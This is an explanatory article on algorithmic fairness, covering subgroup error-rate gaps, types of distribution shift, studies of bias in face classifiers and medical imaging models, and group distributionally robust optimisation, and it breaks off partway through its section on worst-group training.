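# Algorithmic fairness and subgroup performance gaps under distribution shift

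## How group error rates and distribution shift are connected

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated predictions and decisions treat different groups of people. Banks use such predictions to decide who gets a loan, hospitals to decide which patients need another test, and courts to judge how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The predictions come from machine-learning models, programs that find patterns in past cases with known outcomes and apply them to new ones. Developers usually report a model's average accuracy. A model with high average accuracy can still be wrong often for a particular group, especially a small one, and much fairness research is about finding such groups and working out what to do about them.

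Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Models often perform worse when the data change, and the decline can be larger for some groups than for others. A performance gap between groups that looked small in testing can therefore be large in use.

### Errors, group by group

A subgroup is a part of the population that shares one or more attributes, such as sex, age or race, and for which the model's performance is measured separately. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting performance for each subgroup instead of one average. The group gap is the difference between two subgroups in an error rate or some other measure.

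Suppose a clinic uses a model to choose which of its 10,000 patients to send for a further test for some disease. The model gives every patient a risk of either 85% or 5%, and the clinic flags everyone at 85%. Some months later it knows who had the disease. These are invented counts, split by age:

| | Under 75 | 75 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 2,295 | 425 |
| Ill, not flagged | 315 | 25 |
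| Healthy, flagged | 405 | 75 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 5,985 | 475 |
| All patients | 9,000 | 1,000 |

The error rate is the share of patients the model misclassifies, counting both false positives and false negatives. It is (315 + 405) / 9,000, or 8%, for the younger group and 100 / 1,000, or 10%, for the older group.

The false positive rate is the share of healthy people whom the model flags, which is 405 of 6,390 younger patients (6.3%) and 75 of 550 older ones (13.6%). The false negative rate is the share of ill people whom it misses, which is 315 of 2,610 younger patients (12.1%) and 25 of 450 older ones (5.6%). The true positive rate is the share of ill people whom it flags, which is 87.9% for younger patients and 94.4% for older ones. The two-point gap in the error rate therefore combines two larger gaps in opposite directions. Compared with younger patients, healthy older patients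 get an unnecessary test about twice as often, and the model misses ill older patients about half as often. Which of these matters more depends on how unpleasant the test is and how dangerous the disease is.

Fairness researchers have turned such rates into requirements. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Here it flags 30% of the younger patients and 50% of the older ones, so it fails. But a model that made no mistakes would also fail, since 29% of the younger group and 45% of the older group are ill. Hardt, Price and Srebro raised this objection in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). They also objected that a lender could meet the requirement by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each.

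Hardt and colleagues instead proposed equalized odds, which requires false positive rates and true positive rates to be equal across groups. Formally, the prediction should not depend on a person's group once we know their true outcome. A perfect model always meets this criterion. The clinic's model fails both equalized odds and a weaker version they also proposed, equal opportunity. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, on the assumption that the positive outcome is the one people want, such as repaying a loan.

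The model does have calibration within groups, which means that in every group, 30% of the people given a risk of 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other risk it gives. In both age groups, 85% of flagged patients are ill (2,295 of 2,700 and 425 of 500) and 5% of the rest are ill, so a doctor can interpret the risk the same way for a patient in either group.

The model could not easily have passed both tests. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that a score calibrated within each group can also have equal average scores across groups for the ill, and equal average scores for the healthy, only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups. Because this model has only two possible scores, equal average scores amount to equalized odds. In the table, 15% of flagged patients in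 each age group are healthy. But the model flags a larger share of the older group, so false alarms make up 7.5% of all older patients and 4.5% of younger ones. A smaller share of older patients are healthy, which raises their false positive rate further.

### Source, target and the kinds of shift

The source is the population whose data the developer used to train and first test the model. The target is the population the model is later used on. They can be the same place a few years apart. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) gives the example of a model trained to predict incomes with American data from 2014. When it was used to predict incomes for 2018, both its accuracy and its departure from demographic parity changed.

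Outcomes for the source population are already on file, but *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) points out that outcomes for the target population are often expensive to obtain or slow to arrive. A clinic can see at once that its patients have become older, but it cannot tell whether its error rates have changed until it has those patients' outcomes.

Several things can change between source and target. In a subpopulation shift, only the groups' shares change, while the distribution of data within each group stays the same. For example, a clinic might open a branch beside a retirement village, and the share of its patients who are over 75 might rise from a tenth to half, even though the older patients there are just like its older patients elsewhere.

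In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs (the facts about a person that the model receives) changes, but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. For example, a branch in a town of heavy smokers sees more patients with a long smoking history, but a patient with a given history and given readings is as likely to be ill as before. In a label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but the distribution of inputs among people with a given outcome stays the same. For example, more of the people who come in coughing in winter have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as it did in summer.

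Finally, the relation between inputs and outcome can change, which researchers call concept shift. If wages rise, someone with the same job and hours may earn less than $50,000 in 2014 but more than that in 2018. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey of the field, ranks this as the hardest of the shifts in inputs and outcomes. It is hard because a model trained on the old data learns a relation that no longer holds, and adding more old data doesn't correct it.

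Definitions vary, so it helps to check which one a paper uses. The survey, for instance, defines covariate shift only as a change in the inputs and label shift only as a change in how common the outcome is. The stricter definitions above also require something else to stay fixed. That requirement matters most because it identifies which part of what the model learned is still good.

The categories also overlap in the population as a whole. If the clinic's age groups shift to half and half, the share of patients who are ill rises from 30.6% to 37%, although patients of any given age are no more likely to be ill than before. The ill patients are now older on average, so their inputs have changed too and this is not a label shift, though someone with only the totals might mistake it for one.

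*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, represents both source and target as mixtures of the same "domains" (demographic groups, regions, hospitals) with different weights. A subpopulation shift changes the weights of domains already in the training data. If a domain has zero weight in training but a positive weight in use, the model faces a population it has never seen, such as the patients of a new hospital. The distinction is not always clear in practice, since a group may be in the training data but very rare.

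One of Koh and colleagues' examples is a model that identifies land use from satellite images. It was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa. But they chose their ten datasets because the shifts in them do substantial damage. They left out datasets where the shift did not, including a policing dataset on weapon possession across races and locations. The collection is therefore good evidence of how much damage shifts can do, but poor evidence of how often they do substantial damage.

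### What moves the average and what moves the gap

The link between group errors and the overall error is a weighted average, which Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, take as the starting point of their analysis:

overall error = sum over all groups of (the group's share of the population × the group's error)

For the clinic, the average error rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 10% = 8.2%. If the groups' shares shift to half and half and nothing else changes, the average becomes 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 10% = 9.0%, while the gap between the groups stays at 2 points. A pure subpopulation shift can therefore make a model look worse or better overall even though its error rate within each group is unchanged.

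The formula works for any measure that is an average over individual people. This includes false positive rates, but the weights are then the groups' shares of healthy patients, and older patients make up only 7.9% of those. The formula doesn't work for some popular measures, such as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. This measure compares pairs of people, often from different groups, so the overall figure is not an average of the group figures.

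Suppose next that the data within the groups change. The branch has older scanners, say, and the images come out blurrier for frail patients who can't hold still. The younger group's error goes from 8% to 10% and the older group's from 10% to 18%. The new gap follows from the old one:

target gap = source gap + (change in the older group's error − change in the younger group's error)

The gap is now 2 + (8 − 2) = 8 points, four times what it was. If the groups' shares stay the same, the average error rate rises by only 2.6 points, from 8.2% to 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 18% = 10.8%, because the older group makes up just a tenth of the patients. A manager who watches the average might reasonably attribute the rise to a slightly harder set of patients.

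Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) stated this decomposition in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* and applied it to chest X-ray models moved to new hospitals. It separates a gap that existed before the move from the effect of a move that hurt one group more than another, and these two problems call for different remedies. Because the decomposition is an identity that holds for any model and any shift, it cannot explain why one group's error rose more.

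It also shows why the gap alone is a poor measure of harm. If both groups' error rates rise by 10 points, the gap stays at 2 points, though everyone is much worse off. If the younger group's error rate rises to 10% and the older group's stays the same, the gap closes but nobody has gained. Critics of equality requirements call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other.

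In real deployments, group shares and error rates tend to change together. With errors of 10% and 18% and equal shares, the clinic's average error is 14.0%, a rise of 5.8 points. The new mix of patients accounts for 0.8 points of that rise if we change the shares first, and 3.2 if we change the error rates first. Both answers are valid, which is a reason to be careful with reports that attribute some percentage of a decline to a changed population. This ambiguity does not affect the gap between the groups' error rates, which does not depend on their shares.

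Changing group shares leaves the gap alone when the groups whose shares change are the ones being compared, but a shift in other groups' shares can change the gap. Suppose the clinic compares men with women, and at the new branch half of the women but only a tenth of the men are over 75. If error depends on age alone, the women's error rises to 9.0% while the men's stays at 8.2%, so the shift in age has created a gap between the sexes.

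### Why a small group can do worse from the start

None of this explains why the older patients had the higher error to begin with. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) splits a gap in error between groups into variance, bias and noise. Variance comes from having too few examples of a group to learn from. Bias, in the statistical sense, arises when the chosen type of model is too rigid to fit both groups at once. Noise is the remaining part, and it can differ between groups because the available inputs may contain less information about the outcome in one group than in the other. If the groups differ in noise, no model can be expected to equalize their errors unless it gets new information or performs worse than it could for at least one group.

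Rolf and colleagues show the effect of having few examples from a group in a simple case. Some quantity rises with the inputs in the same way for both groups, but each group has a different baseline. Data from both groups help to estimate the common slope, while only a group's own data help to estimate its baseline. The extra squared error from getting the baseline wrong shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples from that group. With 10 examples, it adds about 10% to the error that no model could avoid, and with 1,000 it adds about 0.1%.

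More generally, they model a group's error as

error ≈ A/m^p + B/n^q + C

where n is the number of examples from all groups together, C is the error that remains however much data arrive, and the other letters are constants to estimate. When Rolf and colleagues fitted this to real datasets, the balance between the terms varied a good deal. In a task with photographs of animals and vehicles, the second term practically vanished, so examples from one group did next to nothing for the other. In predicting the ratings in book reviews of two genres, the total mattered more than the genre's own count. They warn against reading much into the exact constants, which were unstable.

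The majority group also has more influence on what the model learns. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, chooses the model with the lowest average error on the training data. If one group makes up 90% of the data, a change that lowers its error by 1 percentage point and raises the other group's by 8 still reduces average error, by 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 points. A model too inflexible to fit both groups well will therefore use the features and cut-offs that suit the majority.

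Imprecise measurement can have a similar effect even when the true relation between input and outcome is identical in both groups. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) considers a linear relation where the model receives the input with random noise added. The noise flattens the best-fitting line, which pulls every prediction towards the population's average. This adds little error for people near that average, but a group whose own average is far from it gets predictions that are consistently too low or too high. The smaller group is usually further away because the larger group has more weight in the population's average.

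*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) reports a simulation with TabPFN, a model that predicts a new case by weighting the labelled cases it is given. Two majority groups made up 90% of those cases and two minority groups the other 10%, but all four groups were equally common at test time. Accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was only about 31% in the worst-served one. For a typical majority case, 97% of the weight went to examples from its own group, compared with 23% for a typical minority case, so predictions for minority cases depended mostly on examples from other groups.

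That is a simulation, though, and recent work with real data has had more mixed results. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models with some initial training and trained them further on datasets of fixed size, varying a given subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. For some subgroups, the share made no difference. A chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not this further training had included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one of its data sources when the further training had included none of them. Neither a subgroup's rarity in the initial training data nor poor initial performance on it predicted whether its share would matter.

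The effect did correlate with the distance between the two subgroups in the model's internal representation of the data. If the model already represents old and young patients in nearly the same way, it learns about as much from an example of one as from an example of the other. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, makes the more general point that if two groups were alike in every way relevant to the task, more data on one would benefit both equally.

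In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data of seven datasets and left the test data unchanged. This caused less unfairness than researchers usually assume. Label bias, where the recorded outcomes are biased against a group, caused more. For example, a disease may go undiagnosed in people with poor access to doctors. The effect of label bias was especially large in combination with proxies, which are inputs from which a model can infer someone's group. A group's small share of the training data is therefore a reason to check its error rate, but only weak evidence of what that rate will be.

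Unequal representation is itself a distribution shift. If the clinic's model comes from a company whose records contained 2% older patients, while the clinic has 10%, then source and target differ from the first day of use. Even when the training data match the clinic's patients exactly, there is a shift for someone who cares how the model does on older patients. The target is then older patients only, so their share goes from 10% in the source to 100% in the target. For this reason, Koh and colleagues treat poor performance on under-represented groups as a case of subpopulation shift, and judge a model by its result on the group where it does worst.

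*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses American census data to examine what kind of shift separates a group from the rest of the population. For income predictions, differences in the inputs explained a fair amount of the performance gap between racial and ethnic groups, much as in a covariate shift. For predictions of who has public health insurance, they generally did not, and giving the model a person's group improved its predictions for nearly all the groups. This is what one would expect if the relation between inputs and outcome varies from group to group.

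### Three views and three disputes

People who agree on this arithmetic still disagree about what a model should achieve. Some want its error rates to be equal across groups, because they think nobody should bear more of its mistakes on account of their group. Others give priority to lowering worst-group error, the error rate of the subgroup that the model serves worst, and accept a gap between groups if that error falls. A third camp wants each group's predictions to be as close as the data allow to those of the best possible predictor, which returns the true probability of the outcome given the available inputs, even if error rates then differ.

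The views differ on three questions. The first is fairness transfer, or whether a fairness property that a developer measured on source data still holds on target data. The second is how much closing a gap lowers overall accuracy or causes levelling down, and whether attention to groups sometimes improves accuracy for everyone. The third is what an audit, a check of a system's results by someone other than its developer, can establish about a system already in use.

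## The case for comparing error rates group by group

A model's mistakes usually harm the people it is wrong about. An ill patient whom a screening model labels healthy may go without treatment. If such mistakes fall more often on one group, its members suffer more of the harm from a system that is supposed to serve everyone. Supporters of equal error rates therefore treat a gap between groups as evidence of a wrong until someone explains it, and they expect whoever built or deployed the model to do so.

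One practical reason to compare error rates group by group is that a patient sees one result and can't tell from it whether the model does worse for people like her. The developer, who chose the training data and the cut-off, can count errors over thousands of people. If the patient had to show that a gap was unjust before anyone looked into it, few gaps would come to light.

Existing disparities in diagnosis are another reason to compare error rates by group. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, point out that Black patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease already go undiagnosed more often than white patients. A model that misses more illness in the same groups adds to that disadvantage, even if no one intended it. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues want equal underdiagnosis rates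 across age, sex and race even where a disease is rarer in one group, because the group with more missed cases is still worse off.

A good average can hide performance gaps between subgroups. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) warn that a company might justify releasing a product by its overall accuracy alone. They define accountability as reporting performance for each subgroup and working to close any gaps. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) would also count the delays, paperwork and appeals that a system imposes on patients or welfare claimants as part of its performance.

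People who favour comparing error rates group by group don't have to require every kind of error to be equal across groups, but they do have to say which kind matters. For a model that decides which patients a doctor sees first, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues chose the error of labelling an ill patient healthy. That patient goes to the back of the queue, whereas one with the wrong diagnosis still gets to a clinician who may notice the mistake.

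### Gender Shades

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify a photographed face as male or female. In two existing test collections, 79.6% and 86.2% of the faces were lighter-skinned, so a product could do well on either collection while failing often on darker faces.

They built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru called the first three types lighter and the other three darker. They preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and cover a wide range of skin tones. These were the error rates:

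| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper describes its measure as one minus the positive predictive value, but the group figures add up to the overall error only if each is the share of that group's faces that the product got wrong.)

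Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but accounted for more than 60% of each product's errors. Checking sex and skin type separately would have understated the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, compared with 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison on the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were more uniform and whose skin types varied most. The error rate for darker women was still between 23.8% and 36.0%, and no product misclassified more than 1.6% of lighter men. This is decent evidence that photo quality doesn't explain the whole gap. However, only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter women, so it means little that all three products made no errors on them.

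The study could not establish the cause. The companies did not disclose their training data, and Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in that data. They argue that an outsider doesn't need to know the cause before asking the company for an explanation.

The companies were able to reduce the gap. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three had released new versions, and their error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker women.

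### Missed illness in chest X-rays

Medicine is a harder case because the outcome is often uncertain. It also matters more, because by May 2024 the FDA had approved 882 medical devices that use AI, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used 707,626 chest X-rays from 129,819 patients at a Boston hospital, Stanford Hospital and the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They trained a standard image model five times on each hospital's collection and five times on all three combined, with a different random starting point each time. The models could label an X-ray "no finding", meaning it showed no sign of any listed disease. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a disease who receive that label.

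In the Boston data, the only collection that included race and insurance type, the model missed illness more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for those with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients who belonged to more than one of these groups. For example, the model missed illness more often in Hispanic women than in white women. The rate was also highest for women and younger patients in the Stanford data and in the combined collection.

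The NIH data showed the reverse, with the highest rates for men and for patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that the rate for the over-80s was based on only 37 images, and that the hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also checked how often the model called a healthy patient ill. Groups with more missed illness generally had fewer of these false alarms. If the model were just worse at reading these groups' X-rays, both errors should have been more common. The researchers concluded that the model was biased towards predicting "healthy" for these groups in particular.

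*Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) gave a less troubling explanation for that pattern. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had used the same cut-off for every group, although the proportion of people who were ill differed between groups. Among Black women in the Stanford data, 21% of those under 40 had no finding, compared with 9% of those over 40. When a larger share of a group is healthy, an ambiguous image from that group is more likely to show a healthy person. A model that has learned this will also classify more of the group's ill members as healthy. This is also why the invented clinic's model missed ill younger patients more often than ill older ones.

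Their other objection concerns the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports. In one check against radiologists' own annotations, the software's score for "no finding" was as low as 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Random label errors blur the comparison between groups, but systematic ones can reverse it. If radiologists overlook illness more often in Black patients, some ill Black patients will be recorded as healthy. A model that copies the radiologists will then match the records and show no gap, while a model that detects the overlooked illness will score worse for Black patients than for white ones. The test and training images came from the same records, so their labels shared any bias. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that the labels might carry the bias of the original diagnoses.

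Later work has mostly supported the critics' view of what causes the gaps. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, review the research and conclude that the gaps tend to disappear once researchers adjust for age, sex and the mix of diseases. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, finds that correcting for differences in how the images were taken reduces the underdiagnosis gap. However, *Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model* (2023) reports similar gaps in a model that detects glaucoma, an eye disease. The model performed worse for women and people under 60, though this result comes from a single dataset.

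The 2021 gaps now have at least a partial explanation, but that doesn't settle whether they are excusable. When the model misses a young woman's illness because most young women are healthy, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues would say the hospital should still do something about it. Critics reply that unequal error rates can be unavoidable when a disease is more common in some groups than in others.

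### A comparison with radiologists

One way to find out whether a gap is avoidable is to check whether people reading the same images have it too. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and the text of their reports, without disease labels. A user describes a condition in words, and the model estimates how well the image fits the description. In theory, training without disease labels leaves less room for inheriting the bias of human labels, though radiologists also wrote the reports.

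The main comparison used 666 Stanford X-rays with reference diagnoses from a panel of radiologists. Three other board-certified radiologists had read the same images. On three conditions, including fluid around the lungs, the model was about as accurate as these three radiologists or better. But its rate of missed illness differed more than theirs between women and men, between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40, between Black and white patients, and between Black women and white men. Yang and colleagues also found that the model had larger gaps than radiologists did on 5,323 images from Vietnam, where the records give only age and sex.

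They then measured the model's gaps without the radiologists:

| Images | Groups | Gap in missed illness |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, "no finding" | Women aged 18–40 and women over 80 | About 20 points |
| Spain, 48 findings | Women and men | Over 5 points for 31 findings; at most 24.1 |
| Spain, 48 findings | Patients aged 18–40 and over 80 | Over 20 points for 45 findings; at most 100 |

The largest figures need some caution. The 100-point gap was for spotting a breathing tube in the neck, which appeared in only 163 images across all ages. The model missed every tube in one age group and none in the other, which happens more easily when one group has only a handful of cases. Still, a gap of over 20 points on 45 of 48 findings is hard to attribute to chance.

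The comparison with radiologists is weaker than it looks. Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, but 666 images and three radiologists are too few to justify such certainty about patients and radiologists in general. They acknowledge the small number of radiologists. About 5% of the images in the full Stanford collection are of Black patients. If the test images have the same mix, roughly 36 are of Black patients, and even fewer are of Black women with a given disease.

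Even so, the result answers part of the earlier criticism. Radiologists made the reference diagnoses by looking at the images, rather than relying on software to extract them from reports. If human readers of the same images spread their misses more evenly across groups, the images alone don't make a gap as large as the model's unavoidable. The model's cut-off may still be partly responsible, since Yang and colleagues used the same one for all patients even though disease was more common in some groups than in others.

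CheXzero, the new type of model, had smaller gaps than a conventionally trained model on the Boston test images but generally larger ones on the four other collections. Naming the patient's group in the question reduced the gaps for some conditions but not for pneumonia.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All these comparisons need a record of the right answer. In the best-known case of algorithmic bias in American health care, the record accurately measured how much patients' care cost rather than how sick they were.

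Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospital they examined automatically enrolled patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile and had a doctor consider those above the 55th. The sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

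This happened because the program predicted next year's medical costs, and the American health care system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses than white patients but cost only 12% more. More of the spending on Black patients also went to things like emergency visits for diabetes complications, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

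An audit of the program's errors in predicting cost would have found little wrong, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. Suppose, for example, that two groups each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will be expensive next year. In each group, a model correctly flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags 20 of the other 900. Measured against cost, the model misses 20% of the expensive patients and has a false positive rate of 2.2% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly.

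Now suppose that in the first group the 100 expensive patients are also the only seriously ill ones. The second group has 200 seriously ill people, but half of them can't get to a doctor and so cost very little. The same model, with the same flags, misses 20 of the 100 seriously ill people in the first group (20%) and 120 of the 200 in the second (60%).

Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much this mattered. According to a summary by NIHCM, a health care research foundation, they replaced healthier white patients above the automatic threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the next Black and white patients in line were equally healthy. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation fully corrected the disparity in illness at the threshold, and a real program with a better target might correct less of it.

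The program's maker confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The maker then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of chronic illnesses. The new target cut the bias by 86% on one measure.

Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the original program as "competently predicting the wrong thing", and they want auditors to ask who chose the target and what it stands in for. This refines the case for comparing groups without rejecting it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing groups, but they needed diagnoses and laboratory results that the program had not been predicting, so an auditor who has only the developer's labels can't make that comparison.

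### Which groups to compare

Even with good labels, someone has to choose the groups. Suppose a clinic has 400 ill patients, 100 in each combination of sex and age, and its model misses these:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 5 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 30 of 200 |
| 75 and over | 25 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 30 of 200 |
| All ages | 30 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 60 of 400 |

The model misses 15% of ill patients in each sex and in each age group, so checking sex and age separately would show no gap. But among ill patients, it misses 25% of younger women and 25% of older men, compared with 5% of younger men and 5% of older women.

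Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their own, more extreme example, a model approves every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else, so it approves half of each sex and half of each race.

Checking every combination soon gets out of hand. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, and 18 define 262,144. Nor can an auditor demand fairness for every conceivable group, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore restrict the audit to groups that a reasonably simple rule can define from protected attributes such as race, sex and age. They then limit the product

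(share of the population that is in the group and has the relevant outcome) × (difference between the group's error rate and the overall rate)

Multiplying a group's error gap by its share of patients gives less weight to very small groups, whose error rates are mostly noise, but it also lets large gaps pass. If the clinic has 4,000 patients, its ill younger women are 2.5% of them, and their miss rate is 10 points above average. The product is 0.25%, so the model would pass with a limit of 0.5%.

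An auditor can look for the worst group without listing them all by searching for a rule that uses only protected attributes to predict whom the model will get wrong. If the rule works, the people it picks out are a group the model serves badly. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is as hard as a standard learning problem with no known fast method that always works. Ordinary machine-learning methods often do well at it anyway, but they can miss a badly served group.

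The problem also arises unintentionally. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) studied four real datasets on crime, law students, school performance and income. Models trained to have equal false positive rates on each attribute separately often still had substantial gaps for combinations of attributes. The datasets were small, from 396 to 2,053 cases, and the researchers measured the gaps on the training data, so the size of the gaps for new people is uncertain. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, still cites this line of work as the reason to check combinations as well as single attributes.

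In practice, researchers check a few groups that they have outside reasons to worry about. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues chose groups with a record of unequal treatment in medicine, and left out any combination of groups with 15 or fewer members. The cut-off is sensible because an error rate from 15 people is very unreliable, but error rates for the rarest combinations go unchecked.

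## The case for protecting the worst-served group

A clinic that opens a new branch doesn't know who will turn up. If most of the branch's patients are over 75, its error rate will be close to the older group's, even if the average error at the old site was low. Some researchers therefore treat fairness as a kind of robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions change. They would choose the model with the lowest error rate on its worst-served group.

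In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues add a moral argument. They treat accuracy as a resource to be shared and borrow the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which holds that a fair arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Rawls also thought such an arrangement would last because minorities would have reason to support it. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is open to the usual criticisms of Rawls, including that his principle is extremely risk-averse. Taken literally, the principle rejects a model that halves the error for 99% of people if it raises the worst-off group's error by 0.1 percentage points.

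### A limit that holds for any mix of groups

The invented clinic's model has an error rate of 8% for younger patients and 10% for older ones. A weighted average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one, so a branch with the same kinds of patients will have an error rate of at most 10%, whatever the mix. It reaches 10% only if every patient is over 75. In general:

highest overall error over all possible mixes = highest group error

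In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) replace a question about unknown future populations with one about a short list of groups. They can do this because lowering the worst-group error lowers the highest overall error that any subpopulation shift can cause.

Suppose a second model has an error rate of 9% in both age groups. Its average error among today's patients is higher than the first model's (9.0% against 8.2%), but it becomes the lower of the two once more than half of the patients are over 75. Someone who wants the lowest average error has to estimate how likely that change is, while someone who wants the lowest worst-group error can pick the second model without an estimate.

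Levelling down doesn't change a model's worst-group error. If two groups have error rates of 8% and 10%, raising the first to 10% closes the gap but leaves the worst-group error at 10%. A sensible developer would therefore break ties by choosing the model with the lower average error.

The limit applies only to changes in the groups' shares, not to changes in the data within a group. Older scanners changed the older patients' data and raised their error from 10% to 18%, so 10% was no longer a ceiling.

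### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that measures how wrong each prediction is and counts confident mistakes more heavily. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the largest group loss instead:

choose the model that minimises: max over groups (average loss on that group's training examples)

The developer needs to know the group of every training example, but not of the people the model later serves. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group. The weights start out equal, and the algorithm then repeats four steps:

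1. Pick a group at random and draw one of its examples.
2. Compute the model's loss on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(step size × loss), then divide all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, with a bigger adjustment if the group's weight is larger.

Here are four rounds with invented losses for two groups. To keep the arithmetic short, both weights change in every round and the step size is 1, which is larger than usual.

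| Round | Loss, larger group | Loss, smaller group | Smaller group's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.73 |

In the first round, the larger group's weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.61 and the smaller group's becomes 0.5 × e^0.8 = 1.11. Dividing each by their sum gives the smaller group a weight of 0.65. The model then learns more from the smaller group, whose loss falls while the larger group's rises. Once the losses are equal, the weights stop changing. If the smaller group's loss stayed higher whatever the model did, its weight would keep rising towards 1.

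A simpler method is to fix each group's weight in advance, for instance in inverse proportion to its size. Sagawa and colleagues proved that for convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), some set of fixed weights gives the same model as group DRO. But finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first, and for neural networks such weights may not exist.

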